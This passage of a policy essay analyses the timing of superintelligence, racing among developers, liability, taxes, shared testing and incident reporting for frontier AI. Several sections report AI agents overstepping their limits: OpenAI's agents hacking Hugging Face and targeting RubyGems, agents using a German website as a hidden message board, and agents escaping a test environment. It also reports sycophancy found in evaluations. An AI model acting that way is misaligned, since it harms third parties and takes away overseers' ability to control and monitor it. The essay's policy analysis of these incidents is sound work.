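(1/k) × ln[μ(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years. Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. With μ at 0.3, the formula gives:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
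|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 30% |
| 10% | 4.5 years | 19% |
| 20% | 5.0 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.1 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1% |

The wait is longest when the rate of learning is moderate, as it is for an adopter waiting for flaws to surface. If research is very slow, too many people die before it makes much difference.

These answers depend on the assumptions. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year changes the wait in the first row from zero to 5.3 years, because the centuries after a successful launch then count for less. Bostrom finds that risk aversion also favours waiting longer, as would a medical breakthrough that kept people alive in the meantime. A better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner, and so does giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor.

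Averaging lifespans across people is questionable. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected share of people who would die. The simple comparison would then favour killing 96 percent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

Leaving out future generations matters even more. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year, the best wait in the 20 percent row rises from 5 years to about 19. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that this wider view would have to be considered before deciding which timing is best overall. Critics have still read the paper as a call to hurry. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

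### The 2026 proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to pace AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*, he proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also voiced support.

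Others objected. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. Fudenberg and Koh cite the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. That warning could be right even if the danger is real, because a limit on speed could both reduce the risk of disaster and keep newcomers out. The design of the limit therefore matters, as does antitrust law.

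On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

Gan models three developers as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research, set to maximize their joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts. But they suggest that a limit on speed could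 add a lot to safety requirements. Making every developer spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, would leave the chance of catastrophe at 54 percent.

Gan also finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. This result is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's result for their middle region, partly because Gan's developers each choose one level of research for the whole period. None of them can slow down on condition that the others do, and speed up again if they don't.

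### What would anyone learn during a slowdown?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances just as fast when the firms slow down. This assumption fits research on existing models, but some safety knowledge may come only from building and studying more capable models, and some only from widespread use.

Suppose safety knowledge advances at half of full speed while the firms race, but half of that progress depends on the firms' own progress on capabilities. Slowing down then slows safety research too, and the firms can stay level with it only at a third of full speed. This raises the hazard at which pacing becomes worthwhile from 5 percent a year to 6.7 percent. If all safety progress depended on more capable models, the firms could avoid risk only by stopping completely, and they would learn nothing while stopped.

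Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a dangerous system and before they deploy it, when researchers can study the system and use it in their work. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a developer racing to that point might not be able to pause there. Bostrom estimates any developer's lead at a few months, and if only the leader pauses, the pause ends when a rival catches up.

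Slowing down without doing safety research can be more dangerous than not slowing down, because people spend longer living with systems that are already risky. Delay is so valuable in Gan's model because a year of that research cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds. A slowdown may also gain less time than it seems to. Computing power keeps growing, so halving the share of it that developers devote to research extends Gan's 18 months to only about 22.

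Amodei's proposal for independent evaluations would produce evidence about the models that evaluators can examine. Developing the tools requested in the July statement is another good use of the time. Engineers can develop ways to check how fast a company is training AI on today's data centres without building more capable AI. Release dates can't replace these checks because they don't show whether a company has slowed work on later models.

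## Who should pay for safety lessons that others use?

Better tests and independent evaluations would help every developer, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay for them. Adopters also have a reason to let others go first, but they could pay one adopter to do it. If one of ten insurers with the usual figures deploys the agent a year before the rest, it can expect 25 and the other nine can expect 63 each, or 592 in total. Without an agreement, each can expect only 25. If the nine followers each paid the first insurer 3.8, all ten could expect 59.2, so going first would be no worse than following.

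Now suppose a flawed agent also costs policyholders 3,000 and nobody compensates them. The expected harm is 900, more than the insurers' combined gain of 592, so society would be better off if nobody went first. But the insurers' own figures haven't changed, so an insurer that doubted anyone else would go first would still deploy to gain 25.

The first firm to deploy should be paid because other firms use its safety lessons for free, but it should also be charged for harm it would otherwise leave uncompensated. A general subsidy for early deployment would encourage reckless releases, and a general tax would discourage useful experiments. It is better to tie the payment to publishing what the firm learned and the charge to the harm it causes.

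### How much should a developer owe?

Choi and colleagues work out how much of the damage a developer should have to pay for. Set its profit from a sound system at 1, and let C be what customers gain beyond the price they pay. A flawed system does total damage D, of which the developer pays L. The developer gains by releasing the system if

1 − μ > μL,

and society gains if

(1 − μ)(1 + C) > μD.

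Dividing society's condition by 1 + C gives the developer's condition, provided that

L = D / (1 + C).

Every gain and loss to society is then 1 + C times the developer's own, so a developer without rivals also makes the right choice between releasing now, testing first and giving up.

If D is 12 and C is 2, the developer should owe 4, and it will release the system if the risk of a flaw is below 20 percent. If it owed the full 12, it would release the system only if the risk were below 7.7 percent, because it would bear all of the harm but receive a third of the benefit. The rule compensates victims for a third of their losses, so somebody else would have to cover the rest. The developer could instead owe the full 12 and receive a subsidy of 2 for a sound system, which would also lead it to release at risks below 20 percent.

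Liability works badly for the largest harms because a developer can't lose more than its assets. If D is 3,000, the developer should owe 1,000, but one with assets of 50 can lose only 50. So it would accept a risk of up to 2 percent when the limit should be 0.1 percent. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer would want to inspect the system before covering it.

Courts also have to connect the harm to the developer. If victims win compensation in only half of cases, the award has to be 8 instead of 4. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was unclear who should be liable when an autonomous system harms the public. That question may come up in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack. The state blames OpenAI's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

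Even the correct level of liability may not stop a race. In the earlier race between two developers, L was 3 and the first mover kept 90 percent of the market. An L of 3 is correct if D is 9 and C is 2, yet both developers still deploy early, and society loses about a quarter of what it would have gained if both had waited. Raising L to about 3.9 would end this race. But the example assumes perfect tests, and with weaker tests the extra liability would also keep some worthwhile systems off the market.

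Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the reasons to race. Public support for open-weight models would give customers an alternative to the first seller, and more computing power for academics could make AI systems more varied. These changes would take time, and nobody can withdraw open weights that turn out to be dangerous. Where these measures aren't enough, Choi and colleagues think direct regulation may be justified.

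Liability also makes free-riding worse. If the first insurer had to pay policyholders another 100 when its agent was flawed, going first would be worth −5 instead of 25, while following would still be worth 63.

### Taxes, limits and two-stage approval

A tax can make firms pay for expected harm in advance, which is useful when victims would find it hard to sue. Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulating all sectors alike helps when firms ignore some of the damage they do, but usually can't produce the best pattern of adoption.

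Suppose a tool that summarises meetings is worth 10 to its users and does expected harm of 1 to others, while an agent that changes records is worth 25 and does expected harm of 30. Taxing both at the average harm, 15.5, would stop the tool and allow the agent, which is the wrong result in both cases. Separate taxes of 1 and 30 would get both decisions right, and so would a ban on the agent alone. However, the regulator would have to know the expected harm from each, which is often what people most need to learn. A ban with no exception for small trials would also prevent people from learning through use.

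Developers and regulators may also disagree about the risk. Suppose release is worth 20 to a developer, and a flaw would cause damage of 100, which the developer would have to pay for. The regulator puts the risk of a flaw at 0.3 and expects harm of 30, but the developer puts it at 0.1, expects to pay 10 and releases the system. Tripling the payment for damage would stop this developer. It would also stop a developer that agreed with the regulator about the risk and had a system worth 40, even though the value of that release would exceed the expected harm of 30.

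Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles conclude that a tax can't fully solve the problem when regulators can't observe what developers believe. They propose a two-stage policy in which the regulator controls the trial, then uses the results to decide on general release. This deals with excessive risk-taking, but trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Regulators may also be too cautious, since people harmed by an approved system are easier to identify than people who would have benefited from a delayed one. Developers would also still have a reason to let a rival go through the first trial.

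### Who should fund the tests?

Suppose a test costs 100 and is certain to reveal within a year whether the insurers' agent is sound. No insurer would pay for it alone, because the answer is worth only 38 to each, although it is worth 380 to all ten together. A government could pay for the test and publish the results, or collect 10 from each insurer to cover the cost.

The developer has a stronger obligation to pay when a flaw is peculiar to its own product, since it profits from the sales. The case for public money or an industry levy is stronger when a test provides information about many systems. If c is 0.1, most of the information from a test is about the system tested, but if c is 0.5, rivals also learn a great deal and should share the cost.

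AI rules could borrow from American pesticide law. A company that registers a product using safety data a rival submitted within the past 15 years generally has to offer the rival compensation, and the two can go to arbitration if they disagree about the amount. This works because both companies sell the same active ingredient. A similar rule for AI would suit two products built on the same model better than two models that only resemble each other.

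Public funding can still disappoint, because early adopters in a large market may hold back and leave the learning to outside testers. Testers that depend on developers for their income may also hesitate to fail them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two new state laws that address this second problem. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

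A central queue would go further by holding back every release until examiners had checked it, as Cal Paterson suggested for software packages. For AI models, it would protect a cautious developer from a rival that skips testing, and nobody would become an unwitting tester.

But a queue needs enough examiners. If a new frontier model arrived every 48 days and a single team took 60 days to examine each one, a model that arrived after a year would wait about three months before its examination began. Developers might also race to join the queue with unfinished models. The regulator could prevent this by rejecting models that fail basic checks, or by giving models that arrive within a few months of each other the same release date.

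### What do developers tell one another?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has the most established arrangement for sharing safety lessons. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Because these exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell how often a warning from one developer has changed what another did.

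There is better evidence that developers have used each other's tests. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it examined, from both companies, except OpenAI's o3. This was a useful outside check for sycophancy, which OpenAI's own checks had missed that April. But the models were already on sale, so the exchange could improve only later releases.

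More arrangements followed the incidents of 2026. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three want to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In August, a group that includes Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange to share intelligence on threats from AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The standards body and the exchange are still plans.

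OpenAI has begun to publish more of its own failures. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out on 16 September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Rivals can use these reports for free, but OpenAI decides what goes into them.

### Incidents that nobody had to report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the threshold.

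The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, but it isn't clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, did not formally report two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public in September. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

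Developers use the European system selectively. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes inquiries by the AI Office into OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission could open formal investigations of both companies this month.

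Even a complete set of reports would teach other developers nothing if only the regulator saw it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. It recommends both, and also recommends extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that come forward early.

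That protection matters because a candid report can become evidence in court. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July and faced a lawsuit from California by November. A developer that expects to pay for every failure it admits has a reason not to look hard for failures. But a safe harbour that cancelled liability would remove the incentive to avoid them. The safe harbour could instead protect developers from penalties for what they report while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

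### Lessons from pilots and reactor operators

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and sends out warnings about hazards. NASA has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. The system has received about two million reports. An equivalent for AI would need to send reports to a body that developers'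 staff trust and that is separate from the agency that imposes fines.

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio, and confused operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, the same sequence led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had never heard about the first incident.

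Reactor owners responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. About every two years, it inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies. The findings stay confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. Government regulation also tightened in that time, so the decline can't be attributed to the peer reviews alone.

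Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety: trust, large shared gains, little to lose if others don't cooperate, little to gain by cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Reactor owners met several of these. Most had a local monopoly, so they could not take one another's customers, and all knew that another meltdown anywhere could close the whole industry. AI developers also have a lot to lose from a rival's disaster, but they compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of a failure might reveal how a model works or how to attack it.

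The nuclear institute also had a regulator behind it that could shut a plant down. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no such regulator. The White House accord of September 2026 does not provide one either. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the American approach as self-regulation. The proposals set out by the Governor of California come closer to the nuclear arrangement. They include mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

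### Can rivals cooperate legally?

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case rests largely on Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September and the public support it received from leaders of the other three companies. The plaintiffs say that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking the government for regulation.

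Amodei had foreseen the problem. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated "or at least enable[d]" talks between developers, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026, most antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

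Antitrust guidance may be enough to let developers share evidence about flaws. A developer that tells a rival how its agents escaped a test environment doesn't limit what either company sells. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. AI developers could share evidence along the same lines by sending reports through an independent body that removes prices, product plans and release dates.

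An agreement on speed is much harder to defend, because its purpose is to restrict what the companies offer. Yet in the models of shared catastrophe, such an agreement is the remedy when racing is dangerous enough. A waiver for these agreements would have to prevent companies from using safety as an excuse to protect their profits, for example by requiring the government to approve the limits and review them regularly. If the government set the limits itself, the developers wouldn't need an agreement.

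### Should legislators wait too?

In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) applies real options to lawmaking and argues that passing a law too early gives up the chance to regulate later with better information. Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, because more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents already exist, along with consumer protection law and the courts.

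The insurance company's rule shows when this argument works. Suppose a law would produce a benefit of 100 if it is well designed and a loss of 60 if it is a mistake, even if it is later repealed. The chance of a mistake is 0.4. Let q be the chance that waiting a year would reveal the mistake.

| Situation | Loss from a mistaken law | δ | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving danger | 60 | 0.9 | q is above 17% |
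| Fast-moving danger | 60 | 0.7 | q is above 64% |
| Fast-moving danger, law expires unless renewed | 30 | 0.7 | Never |

A fast-moving danger lowers δ because much of the law's benefit would come in the first year. An expiry date makes a mistake less harmful. In the last row, legislators should act now even if they were certain to know more in a year.

Legislators also learn nothing by waiting unless somebody produces the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, accepts that acting too early could entrench bad policies but warns that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. SB 53 is thus the equivalent of an adopter's pilot. Rinehart argues that for existential risks "detection is more important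 than prevention", which is a reason to require incident reports. The case for waiting is stronger for detailed technical standards, because they could soon be out of date and companies may spend years building their systems around them.

California's experience shows legislators learning this way. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that even OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the state should have kept the original. Ziosi reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Legislatures can free-ride too, and other states can now correct California's reporting threshold before they copy the rest of its law.
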